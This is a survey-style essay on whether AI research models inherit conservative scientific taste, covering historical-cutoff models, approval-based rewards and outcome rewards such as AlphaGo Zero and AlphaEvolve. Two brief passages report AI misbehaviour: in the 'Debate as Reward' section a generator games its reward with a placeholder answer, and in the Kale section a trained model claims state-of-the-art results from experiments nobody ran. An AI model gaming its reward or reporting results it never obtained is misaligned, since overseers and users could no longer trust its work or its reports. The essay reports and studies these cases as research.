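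If one judge's taste is the problem, a program could use several judges, but the outcome depends on how it combines their scores. Suppose three judges score an unusual proposal 9, 2 and 2 out of ten and a safe one 5, 5 and 5. The averages are 4.3 and 5, so the safe proposal wins. If the program instead keeps anything that at least one judge rates highly, the unusual proposal survives, but so does more nonsense.

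Models may not differ enough in taste for this to work. Gangloff's two judges, models from Alibaba and Meta, agreed closely with each other. He also found that individual mathematicians have stable tastes of their own, but that these differences are small compared with the taste they share. Judges with different tastes might have to be trained on different text, such as the literature of separate fields or periods.

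Novelty search shows that an archive can work without a model of interest, at least in a maze, but somebody still has to decide what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley recorded where the robot stopped. If they had recorded the colour of the floor beneath it, the same algorithm would have explored colours. Hughes and colleagues make the same point when they place interest in the observer's choice of what to predict. For research ideas, difference is usually measured by embedding distance, using a model that was also trained on human text.

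Dropping the judge also means running experiments on the endless variants that OMNI was designed to avoid. As a compromise, an agent with 1,000 experiments could reserve 100 for ideas that its judge had rejected. If one in a hundred rejected ideas were valuable, and a single experiment were enough to show it, the agent would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. It would also learn how often its judge was wrong, which it could not learn from a larger archive or a second judge.

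## Models trained on historical text as a test

Researchers can now build something close to the imagined judge with the taste of 1975. A historical-cutoff model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. To use one as a test, researchers pick a discovery made after that date, give the model the evidence scientists had at the time, and see whether it reaches the new theory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

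The test bears directly on whether models inherit assumptions, because nearly all the text in such a corpus assumes the old theory. It could also settle an argument about whether language models can propose new hypotheses. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that they have mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for proposing a new hypothesis to explain what they observe. His case study is general relativity. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar argument using the case of Max Planck, who had to propose a physical possibility that classical theory did not contain.

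### Why pretending is a weak substitute

Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911 would be much cheaper than training one on historical text. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on three models. The hardest questions asked what would have followed if events after the cutoff had never happened. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer.

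| Model | Told its cutoff date | Also told to think step by step | Also told to restate the cutoff and recall dated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning brings up relevant facts from after the cutoff. When they asked Llama whether a named historical event had happened yet, thinking step by step raised its success rate from 72% to 82%. Step-by-step thinking hurts when the question is related to knowledge from after the cutoff but doesn't name it. Rediscovery tests ask this kind of question, and they also require a lot of reasoning. The three models are no longer new, so current ones may follow the instruction better.

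Another approach is to disguise the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark ideas as puzzles without their technical terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. In one experiment, a model with 20 billion weights saw pairs of explanations, such as special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. It was right in 87% of 60 trials with the original names, and in 48%, no better than guessing, when every name had been replaced. Even with the names replaced, it got relativity right every time, because the factor (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever letters are used.

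Memory may not be the whole explanation. Two of the five cases were invented, so the model can't have read about them, yet it scored 83% on them with the names and 25% without. The names may have made the right answer easier to spot.

### The models that exist

Training on old text from the start avoids these problems in principle. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest such models, which has 13 billion weights. Talkie learned from 260 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Its developers chose that date because American copyright has expired on works published up to then. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens. GPT-1900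 and GPT-1905, from another developer, each have 3.29 billion weights. GPT-1905 learned from about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers. According to its model card, that text covers Lorentz's electron theory and Planck's early work but not special relativity, which would make the model a natural candidate for a relativity test.

Luo and colleagues compared several of these models on 1,744 historical events from Wikipedia, all of which a modern model could describe and date correctly. A historical model passed if its answer included something correct that wasn't already in the question. They also gave the models multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. The table gives the results for the harder set, on which guessing would score about 25%.

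| Model | Last year of text | Described events before the cutoff | Described later events | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |

Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer weights than talkie, scored 51.6% on the science questions. The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a test of everyday common sense in old-fashioned prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0% and TypewriterLM's from 36.2% to 40.0%. Even so, a model that scores barely above chance on school science is unlikely to revise the foundations of physics.

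Part of the trouble is that everything from 1930 has to be scanned from paper, and the software that reads the scans makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on such scans reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern AI transcribes more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts.

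These models know their own period well. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions built from texts written between 1831 and 1930. Talkie gave better probabilities to the right answers than the modern models tested this way, including one more than five times its size. But commercial models did better when models had to write their own answers, as a rediscovery test requires.

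### Leaks

A historical-cutoff model is only useful if its training data contains nothing from after the cutoff. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion weights, could list Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws. The current version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that began before 1913. The library catalogue dated volumes by the year their series began, so later volumes got past the filter.

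Leak rates below 1% can understate how many later events appear in the training text, because the models recall little of what they were trained on. TypewriterLM could describe 20.3% of the events its training text should cover and 0.6% of the later events, which the text should not cover. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate as the others, its training text covers roughly 3% of the later events (0.6/20.3). The true share could be higher, since a leak is often a passing mention that a model would struggle to recall. An average over wars and treaties also can't show whether a single modern footnote about relativity got into the training text.

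*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, points out that testing a model on the words used to filter its corpus partly measures the filter. The developers therefore added 14 modern words that the filter never used, such as those for penicillin, radar and transistor. They measured surprise in bits per byte, which is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability. The new words scored 4.0, about the same as the filtered ones, compared with 0.9 for words of the period.

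Modern knowledge can also enter these models during post-training. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, then trained talkie on its own conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Each answer it learned to imitate could use only words from a particular old passage and a short list of function words. On the benchmarks they ran, this restriction did little to hurt its performance compared with GPT-1900, which had imitated a modern model's answers.

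### Attempts at rediscovery

So far, no sound experiment has shown a historical-cutoff model arriving at relativity, quantum theory or anything comparable. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether talkie could come up with inventions such as the helicopter (patented in 1935), but they do not report trying this.

The nearest thing to a completed test is in astronomy. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained a model of 110 million weights on general books with the astronomy filtered out, then on works from before Copernicus, such as Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *De Caelo*. The model then completed sentences, such as one about why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. A language model labelled 1,680 completions. The trained model clearly asserted that the Earth moves in 3.3% of them, but about 94% of the completions were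 only partly coherent. In one, it wrote that the whole Earth "moves on its axis" in the middle of a muddled passage about Saturn and the zodiac.

This is weak evidence of discovery. Before the same model was trained on any astronomy, slightly more of its completions (4.2%) stated that the Earth moves, so the idea probably didn't come from reasoning about planets. De Bernardis attributes the idea to recombination, provided that the filter worked, but the general books included fairly recent ones, and he can't rule out that some modern astronomy remained. The model may also have picked up the idea from Aristotle and Ptolemy, who discuss a moving Earth in order to reject it.

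*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested a much smaller discovery, the number zero. Models about the size of GPT-2 could not extend their arithmetic to zero unaided, whether or not they had also learned language. They improved a great deal after tens or hundreds of examples, and earlier training on language roughly halved how many they needed. This fits the view that a prior helps a model learn a new concept quickly but doesn't produce the concept by itself, at least in models this small.

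GPT-1900's developer has gone furthest towards a test in physics. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* lists a series of training stages that includes physics texts from before 1900 and ends with "discovery RL" (reinforcement learning). According to the card, the standard GPT-1900 base model includes some data from after 1900, so a rediscovery by a model built on that base would prove little. Reinforcement learning adds a risk even with a clean base. If the reward depends on a judge's knowledge of modern physics, it can gradually steer the model towards relativity, even if the training text never mentions it.

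Talkie's most interesting result was in programming, which did not exist in 1930. Given a few sample Python programs and 100 tries per problem, it solved some very simple problems. Shown a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is much simpler than devising a new theory, but Talkie could not have recalled the answer from its training text.

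### Worlds where the laws are different

Researchers can also change the answer instead of removing it from the training text. NewtonBench, a 2025 benchmark, alters known physical laws, and a model must find the altered versions through simulated experiments. A model that relies on the textbook law will get the wrong answer.

Suppose that in a simulated world gravity falls off with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Doubling the distance then leaves 35% of the force, where Newton's law predicts 25%. If each measurement has a standard error of 5 percentage points and the readings keep coming out at 35%, each reading is exp(10²/(2 × 5²)), or about 7.4, times as likely under the altered law as under Newton's. A model that starts out 999 to 1 in favour of Newton's law should still favour it by about 2.5 to 1 after three readings, but should favour the altered law by about 3 to 1 after four.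 Reporting Newton's law after three readings is therefore sensible, while still reporting it after ten is conservative.

This design lets experimenters run many trials with the strongest current models and control how strong the evidence is. But a new exponent leaves the rest of Newton's framework in place, whereas relativity changed what physicists meant by time and distance. A model that passes has shown that it will follow data over a formula it remembers, which is necessary for leaving a paradigm but probably not enough. A model may also guess that a simulated universe has unusual laws, a hint that working researchers don't get.

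### Predicting what researchers did next

Current models can be given a similar test using papers published after their training ended. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measured how much help a model needs to arrive at the central idea of such a paper. The model asks multiple-choice questions and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the answers. If the first model gave the chosen answer probability *p*, that answer counts as −log₂ *p* bits of help.

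Their example uses ResNet, a well-known image-recognition network design. The model gives computer vision a probability of 0.30 as the paper's field, so that answer counts as 1.74 bits. Three answers totalling 7.38 bits lead it to the idea. Without the guide, the model would pick answers at random according to its own probabilities. Its chance of picking these three would be the product of their probabilities, 2^(−7.38), or about 0.6%. Other routes may lead to the same idea, so its chance of getting there unaided is at least 0.6%.

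The real targets were 87 papers that had topped the daily list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, between May and early September 2026. The median was 69.9 bits for Claude Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Claude Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for the open-weight GLM 5.3. Seventy bits guarantees only about one chance in 10²¹. Wen and colleagues warn that models may still have good ideas, just as a model can write good prose even though its chance of producing any particular page is tiny. Human experts would presumably need many bits too, and without a human score nobody can tell whether 70 is a lot.

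About 12 of Opus 5's 72 bits went to finding the field and 44 to key terms missing from its draft, which were typically outside its first guesses. Some of those 44 bits are unavoidable, because a paper's concepts are more specific than its topic. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. On 40 earlier papers, with a looser standard for a match, Opus 5's median rose from 45.0 to 54.6 bits at its highest reasoning setting, while Fable 5.1's fell slightly. The median fell from 100.6 bits for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 for GLM 5.3, which has the same base model. Post-training can therefore greatly improve how well a model anticipates research, unless the newer version was trained on more recent material.

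As with Tang and Yang's measure of frontier coverage, a good score may only mean that a model predicts research fashions well. To measure conservatism, researchers could sort the target papers by whether they drop one of the field's assumptions, then compare how hard the two groups are to predict. If models are conservative, papers that keep the assumptions should be easier to predict, though perhaps also because they are simpler.

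### What success or failure would prove

If a historical-cutoff model fails to arrive at relativity, the most likely explanation at present is that it is too weak. Gaps in its training data could also be responsible. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's corpus, and although its library books include science, most of what physicists were arguing about in journals may be missing. To separate weakness from conservatism, researchers could give the same model the evidence for routine results from just after its cutoff as well as for revolutionary ones. If it reached neither, it would be too weak for the test. If it reached only the routine results, conservatism would become a serious explanation.

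Talkie has a counterpart with the same design trained on modern web text, and comparing the two helps separate the effect of old text from the effect of model size. The separation is imperfect because the two corpora also differ in subject matter and transcription errors. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a historical one only in its training cutoff.

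A success would need just as much care, because the person who writes the prompt knows the answer. Physicists in 1904 had many unsolved problems and didn't know that the ether was the one to take as evidence against their theories. Someone who gives the model only Maxwell's equations and the failed attempts to detect the ether has already made that choice for it. Wen and colleagues' idea of measuring human help in bits gives a way to account for this. Picking the right problem out of 1,000 equally plausible ones supplies about 10 bits. If a physicist then picks the one answer that contains relativity out of 10,000 the model writes, that supplies about 13 more. Such a success would show that the model could find both the problem and the answer unaided about once in ten million tries.

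Even a clean success would be a single, famous case, and a model that discarded assumptions at random would occasionally discard one that was actually wrong. The test therefore also needs cases where the old theory was right, such as the problem of the moon's perigee before 1750, when giving up the inverse-square law would have been a mistake. It needs many cases of both kinds, since a model that missed all of 20 discoveries could still have a true success rate as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A rediscovery that met these conditions would be strong evidence against Zahavy's claim, while repeated failures by small models would hardly support it.

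Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a larger historical model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. But the supply of old text is finite, so historical models will probably remain much weaker than the models that now do research.

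## Training on predicted approval

Historical models are too weak to do research, so building a better language-model researcher means improving a current model. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, but a research proposal has no correct answer to check it against. Several groups therefore use an approval reward, a training signal that predicts what reviewers, citing authors or expert raters would favour. They train a reward model on records of past approval, such as citations, review scores or one researcher's ratings. They then freeze the reward model and use it to score another model's proposals, so that the second model learns to write proposals that score well.

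### From citations to a reward

Raw citation counts depend heavily on a paper's age and field, so Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count, so 20 citations against 10 qualified but 100 against 80 did not. This left 720,341 pairs. A model read the title and abstract of each paper in a pair, guessed which had more citations, and received a reward of 1 if it was correct.

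This training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion weights from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The trained judge also picked the paper with the higher ICLR review score in 88.5% of pairs, which suggests that reviewers and citing authors share much of their taste. In one example, it preferred a paper on an optimization algorithm to one on generating training data. Its reasoning was that optimization methods stay useful for longer. This is a sensible way to predict attention, but it will also tend to favour work on established tools.

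In the second stage, a model read a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote several follow-up ideas. The reward model compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three LLM judges preferred the larger trained model's ideas to the untrained model's in 81.5% of cases. When Tong and colleagues used a reward model with no citation training, the figure was 73.0%. Equally good models would each win 50%, so roughly three-quarters of the gain over 50% did not depend on citations.

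### Rewarding expected impact

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) objected in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that Tong's pairs compare papers with different aims, which lets a judge succeed by recognising popular topics. They sampled 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and used a language model to extract each paper's research goal and idea, leaving out the results. They divided each paper's citations by its age in years and sorted the papers into five classes, from at most 0.32 citations a year to 40 or more.

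Half of the papers were for the reward model and half for the idea generator, to make it harder for the generator to exploit memorised papers. The reward model put 48.0% of test papers in the right class and 90.6% within one class of it. GPT-5 put 27.7% in the right class. But each paper supplied only one goal and one idea, so the reward model still had no rival ideas for the same goal to compare, and it could learn that some goals are popular.

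The generator, a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, first learned to imitate the published ideas. During reinforcement learning, it then wrote four ideas for each goal, and each idea earned a reward of 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 or 5, depending on its class. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the four ideas earn 1.25, 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75, their adjusted scores are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Training makes the last idea more probable and the first two less probable, even if one of those two is the only idea that questions the goal's assumptions.

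Kale and colleagues used three OpenAI models to judge the gain on 7,472 test goals. Each model was given the goal, the published idea and a generated idea, and judged whether the generated idea was impactful relative to the published one. The table shows how often the models judged that it was.

| Judge | Untrained model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
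| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority of the three | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

Reinforcement learning did best with every judge, but the judges differed widely on how good the ideas were. GPT-4.1 usually judged in the ideas' favor and GPT-5.1 usually judged against them, so the majority vote closely follows GPT-4o. Imitation lowered the ideas' ratings from GPT-4o and raised them from the other two. Kale and colleagues also report a score that gives more weight to success against well-cited ideas. They give 0.763 for the final model, but their formula can't produce less than about 0.93 with 3,860 successes, so the plain percentages are safer to use.

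No human experts rated the generated ideas, and nobody carried them out. Kale and colleagues say that reinforcement learning made the ideas more concrete, which may be what the judges liked. One goal given to the model was to use vision transformers to tell real faces from fake ones in colour, infrared and depth images. The untrained model proposed a separate encoder for each kind of image and a module to combine them. After reinforcement learning, it proposed much the same plan with more parts, gave most of them names and acronyms, and claimed state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks, although nobody had run the experiments.

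### Debates and personal taste

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) rewarded a model for proposing the same methods as papers accepted at ICLR 2024. The model answered research questions extracted from those papers. Two language-model "analysts" debated whether each answer matched the core method in the paper's abstract, and a third model gave a reward of 1 or 0.

The debate was meant to stop the generator from cheating. In earlier versions, it sometimes wrote only a placeholder such as "the answer part", and the judge, which had the real abstract, filled in the missing idea itself and rewarded the match. On 177 examples that experts had labelled, a single judge was right in 85% of the cases where it gave a reward, and the debate was right in every case where it gave one. Salimi and colleagues report that their model beat earlier systems on experts' ratings of novelty, feasibility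 and effectiveness.

This reward is the most restrictive of the group because a better solution earns nothing if it differs from the published one, even with a perfect judge. The reward does favour ideas that were new to the model, since the papers came out after its training data ended, but reviewers had approved all of those papers.

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 2,000 ideas from each of two PhD students and three language models, and trained a separate reward model on each rater's ratings. The reward model trained on the second student's ratings ordered pairs of ideas as that student did 80.0% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings. The raters' tastes therefore differ, and a reward model can learn some of the difference.

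The first student preferred ideas from the model trained for them to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the second did in 17 of 30. If the models were equally good, scores at least that high would occur by chance about 10% and 29% of the time, respectively. This is weak evidence that the training matched people's tastes, although the language-model raters consistently preferred the models trained for them.

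### Night science

Some biologists use "day science" for testing hypotheses and "night science" for the loose, intuitive exploration that produces them. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to move between the two. The agent received only the title of a National Science Foundation grant and took up to five steps towards a proposal. It could search the literature, simulate a debate, write, stop, or use a "spark", which identifies an assumption and inverts it.

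For most steps, the agent also chose a level of creativity, called spark. At the lowest level, it challenges a narrow assumption of the current proposal, and at the highest, one held by the whole field. GPT-4.1, which could consult retrieved papers, scored only the final proposal, on its distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance. The reward was the average of these three scores, so it didn't directly measure the creativity of each step.

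A language model then compared the proposals with reference proposals that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from funded projects. The untrained model with 8 billion weights won 2.5% of the comparisons on originality, and the trained model won 56.3%. On predicted citations, judged by Tong's model, they won 0.5% and 29.9%. GPT-5.1 both wrote the references and judged originality, but the trained model also beat GPT-4.1's proposals on originality 87% of the time. For a grant on improving online lectures, GPT-4.1 suggested dividing recordings into sections and adding chatbots. One version of the trained model suggested putting deliberate errors into lectures for students to find.

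### Does approval deepen conservatism?

A model's pretraining text includes failed theories, old books and arguments that reviewers rejected. An approval reward scores ideas by what the field favoured, so training makes the favoured ones more common. Suppose that 10% of a model's ideas are unconventional and earn 1.25 on Kale's scale, while the rest earn 3.75. The formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1 multiplies the odds of a conventional idea by exp(2.5), or about 12, which reduces the unconventional share to 0.9%. The more accurately the reward model predicts the field's taste, the more closely training reproduces that taste, including its mistakes. Kale and colleagues warn that citations may reflect "dominant research paradigms".

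The argument assumes that the reward model scores good unconventional ideas too low. One reason to expect this is that some papers are recognized late. A paper that got 2 citations a year for ten years and then 100 a year would be in the second-lowest class on Kale's scale after ten years. After fifteen, its average would be about 35 a year, still short of the top class. The papers in Kale's dataset had between one and sixteen years to collect citations, so the labels would miss many late successes. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the problem too, but neither group measured how often it occurs or whether it affects unconventional papers more. Using only papers from decades ago would capture more late successes, but it would also teach the model the tastes of that time.

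A good reply to this argument is that the riskier papers in Foster and colleagues' data received more citations on average. Published papers also leave out failed projects, so a reward model trained on them may favour bold ideas more than a cautious scientist would. But the papers in that data were risky only in the chemicals they studied, so they don't show that leaving a paradigm brings more citations.

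### Predictions that make themselves true

Predictions of what is worth pursuing can also change what people pursue. Khosrowi (2026), in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, compares this to an economic model whose prediction of trouble at a bank leads customers to withdraw their money, which causes the trouble. He calls such effects performativity. A recommendation may lead scientists to good projects they would have missed, or away from good ones they would have pursued.

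Suppose two equally promising topics in one subfield each have 100 papers and attract 100 new papers a year. A system recommends the first topic, and each year 30 papers that would have been on the second are written on the first instead. If every new paper cites ten of the original papers on its topic, after two years the originals average 26 citations on the first topic and 14 on the second. This difference is large enough to meet Tong's rule, so the next reward model would learn to score the first topic higher.

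Developers normally check such systems against papers that the systems couldn't have influenced. Khosrowi argues that once scientists follow the recommendations, accuracy partly measures how much the system influences them. Nobody can observe what they would have done without the recommendations, so he thinks it may take experiments to find out. Recommendations could also lower accuracy, because scientists might avoid a recommended topic to escape competition. He concedes that adoption is still largely speculative.

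Khosrowi also objects to treating predictions as recommendations. Two ideas may be likely to appear together in a future paper because well-funded laboratories already work on both, which doesn't make the combination worthwhile. Choosing unlikely ideas doesn't solve this. Khosrowi describes a system by Sourati and Evans that looks for promising hypotheses scientists are unlikely to consider, but he points out that being overlooked doesn't make a hypothesis worthwhile either. Someone still needs an independent standard for which ideas are worth pursuing.

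### Rewards for distance and dissent

Developers could add such a standard to the reward, as Kargupta and colleagues did with distance from earlier work. Their feasibility score partly offsets this, because it favours methods with precedent and rates a plan by its weakest phase. For example, a bold proposal that scores 0.9 for distance, 0.2 for feasibility and 0.8 for relevance would average 0.63, while a conventional one that scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 would average 0.67. The spark action, unlike the reward, targets assumptions directly. Without spark and debate, originality fell by 23 points.

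Gu's method could in principle reward the taste of a scientist who rejects the field's main assumptions, but neither student was chosen as a dissenter. The reward also subtracts penalties when a general-purpose model rates an idea as infeasible, insignificant or unoriginal, so a dissenter's ideas would still have to satisfy that model. Removing these penalties hurt results more than removing the personal taste score.

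Only Kargupta and colleagues report the variety of ideas after training as a main result. Kale, Tong and Gu instead report win rates and accuracy, and the main results of Salimi and colleagues are quality ratings. Kargupta and colleagues sorted proposals into the seven types of method that Chen and colleagues used, and separately into seven types of contribution. A value of 1 in the table means that a model's proposals are spread evenly across all seven types.

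| Model | Variety of methods | Variety of contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.738 | 0.370 |
| GPT-4.1, no further training | 0.785 | 0.439 |
| Trained, creativity set only by temperature | 0.792 | 0.339 |
| Trained, no creativity levels | 0.888 | 0.390 |
| Trained night-science agent | 0.943 | 0.425 |
| Same agent, with intermediate steps also rewarded | 0.853 | 0.362 |

Training widened the range of methods in every version, so reinforcement learning on a judge's scores doesn't have to narrow a model's ideas. The range of contributions shrank slightly in two versions, and GPT-4.1 had the widest range without any of this training. As in Chen and colleagues' study, variety of form doesn't show that the ideas drop any of the field's assumptions. The reward also explicitly favoured distance from earlier work, unlike Tong's and Kale's rewards. None of these studies tested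 whether training on citations alone makes a model's ideas more alike or more orthodox.

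## Training on experimental results

An outcome reward is a training signal computed from the result of an experiment, a proof check or a benchmark, so a model can be rewarded for an idea that works even if every reviewer disliked it. If approval rewards mostly reproduce a field's taste, outcome rewards could correct that taste, provided the model tries enough ideas outside it to find out which ones work.

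### The argument for outcome rewards

The best-known argument for training on experimental results is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by Silver and Sutton (2025). David Silver led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They object to "human prejudgement", where an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. An agent that learns from such scores can't discover a strategy that its raters underrate. Silver and Sutton would instead reward a tutoring program with its pupils' exam results, or a materials-science agent with measurements from a simulator.

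Silver and Sutton also use history to illustrate how an agent could inherit assumptions. An agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent that never tests its beliefs against the world would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

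Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. So a model can start from human work and still learn mostly from results.

Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning mastered simulations with one precise reward but never extended to open-ended problems. They expect agents that act on computers and in laboratories to handle such problems. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further than AlphaProof by using no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital.

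### What results have already found

Three systems from DeepMind supply most of the evidence. In each one, people fixed a good deal before the search began.

| System | What it searched | What people fixed | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Ways of playing Go | The rules, the network design and the search procedure | Corner sequences that players had not known |
| DiscoRL (2025) | Learning rules for game-playing agents | The games, and learning by gradient descent on a loss | A rule that uses predictions nobody had defined |
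| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Computer programs | The problem, a starting program and the scoring code | Better solutions to some open problems |

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. For each position, a network gives every move a probability *P* and estimates who will win. The program then runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U* at every step. *Q* is the average result found so far after that move, and *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of times simulations have tried the move. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the moves the simulations favoured and its estimate towards the actual winner.

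The bonus makes the search try improbable moves. Suppose two moves look equally good, and the network gives the first a probability of 98% and the second 2%. After 49 tries, the first move's bonus is 0.98/50, which is below the second's 0.02, so the search tries the second. If that move turns out better, its *Q* rises and the search returns to it.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A more informative comparison was with a second network of the same design that learned to predict experts' moves. This network played better at first and always predicted human moves more accurately, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences and later preferred previously unknown variations.

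A program trained on human games can still play surprising moves, however. The program that beat Lee Sedol began by imitating experts, and it played the famous move 37. *Beyond hill climbing* (Air Street Press, 2026), a write-up of a talk by Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind, says no human would have played that move. Raileanu argues that Go has a clean reward, while in science somebody has to decide what counts as progress. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis were similarly careful to recommend that program's technique for other "structured problems", such as protein folding.

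DiscoRL comes closer to research, because its product is a learning algorithm. Reinforcement-learning agents improve by reducing a loss, which people normally write as a formula. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network that started with random weights. Many agents learned to play games using the loss it computed, and the researchers adjusted the network to make the agents score better. The agents also made extra predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and the trained network used them to anticipate events such as large rewards.

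A rule for training agents, developed on 57 Atari games, also worked on two families of games that weren't used to develop it. A version developed on all three families did well in further games, including NetHack and Sokoban. The search that found the rule took nothing directly from the literature, but people had built in gradient descent on a loss, so the rule is more like a new optimizer than a replacement for gradient descent.

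### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve uses results to select among a language model's proposals without changing the model's prior. The model rewrites computer programs, a scoring program runs each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the model's weights never change, unlike in methods such as TTT-Discover that train the model on the problem itself.

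AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications, so using it twice for the 4 × 4 case takes 7², or 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calculates that, when AlphaEvolve's method is applied repeatedly to large *N* × *N* matrices, the work grows as *N*^2.792, compared with *N*^2.807 for Strassen's. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system described in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, treated matrix multiplication as a game. Each move corresponds to one multiplication and loses one point, so shorter algorithms score higher, however odd they look.

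On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Later systems need fewer attempts. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that ShinkaEvolve throws out programs that are too similar to earlier ones and has set records on several tasks with as few as 150 samples. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

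A system can improve its score without a new idea. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four of these agents on 16 tasks and used a model to sort every edit into nine types. The most common edit was changing a number, such as a step size. About 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. Most runs had one lucky improvement and then little progress, and the winning program was typically only four to six edits from the starting program.

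Changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score than changes to its numbers, but the models made structural changes less often. This suggests that the models' habits limited these searches at least as much as the scoring did. However, the models may have changed numbers more often because doing so is easier and rarely breaks anything. The automatic labels agreed well with a human check overall, but not on edits that bring in outside libraries, one of the most helpful types.

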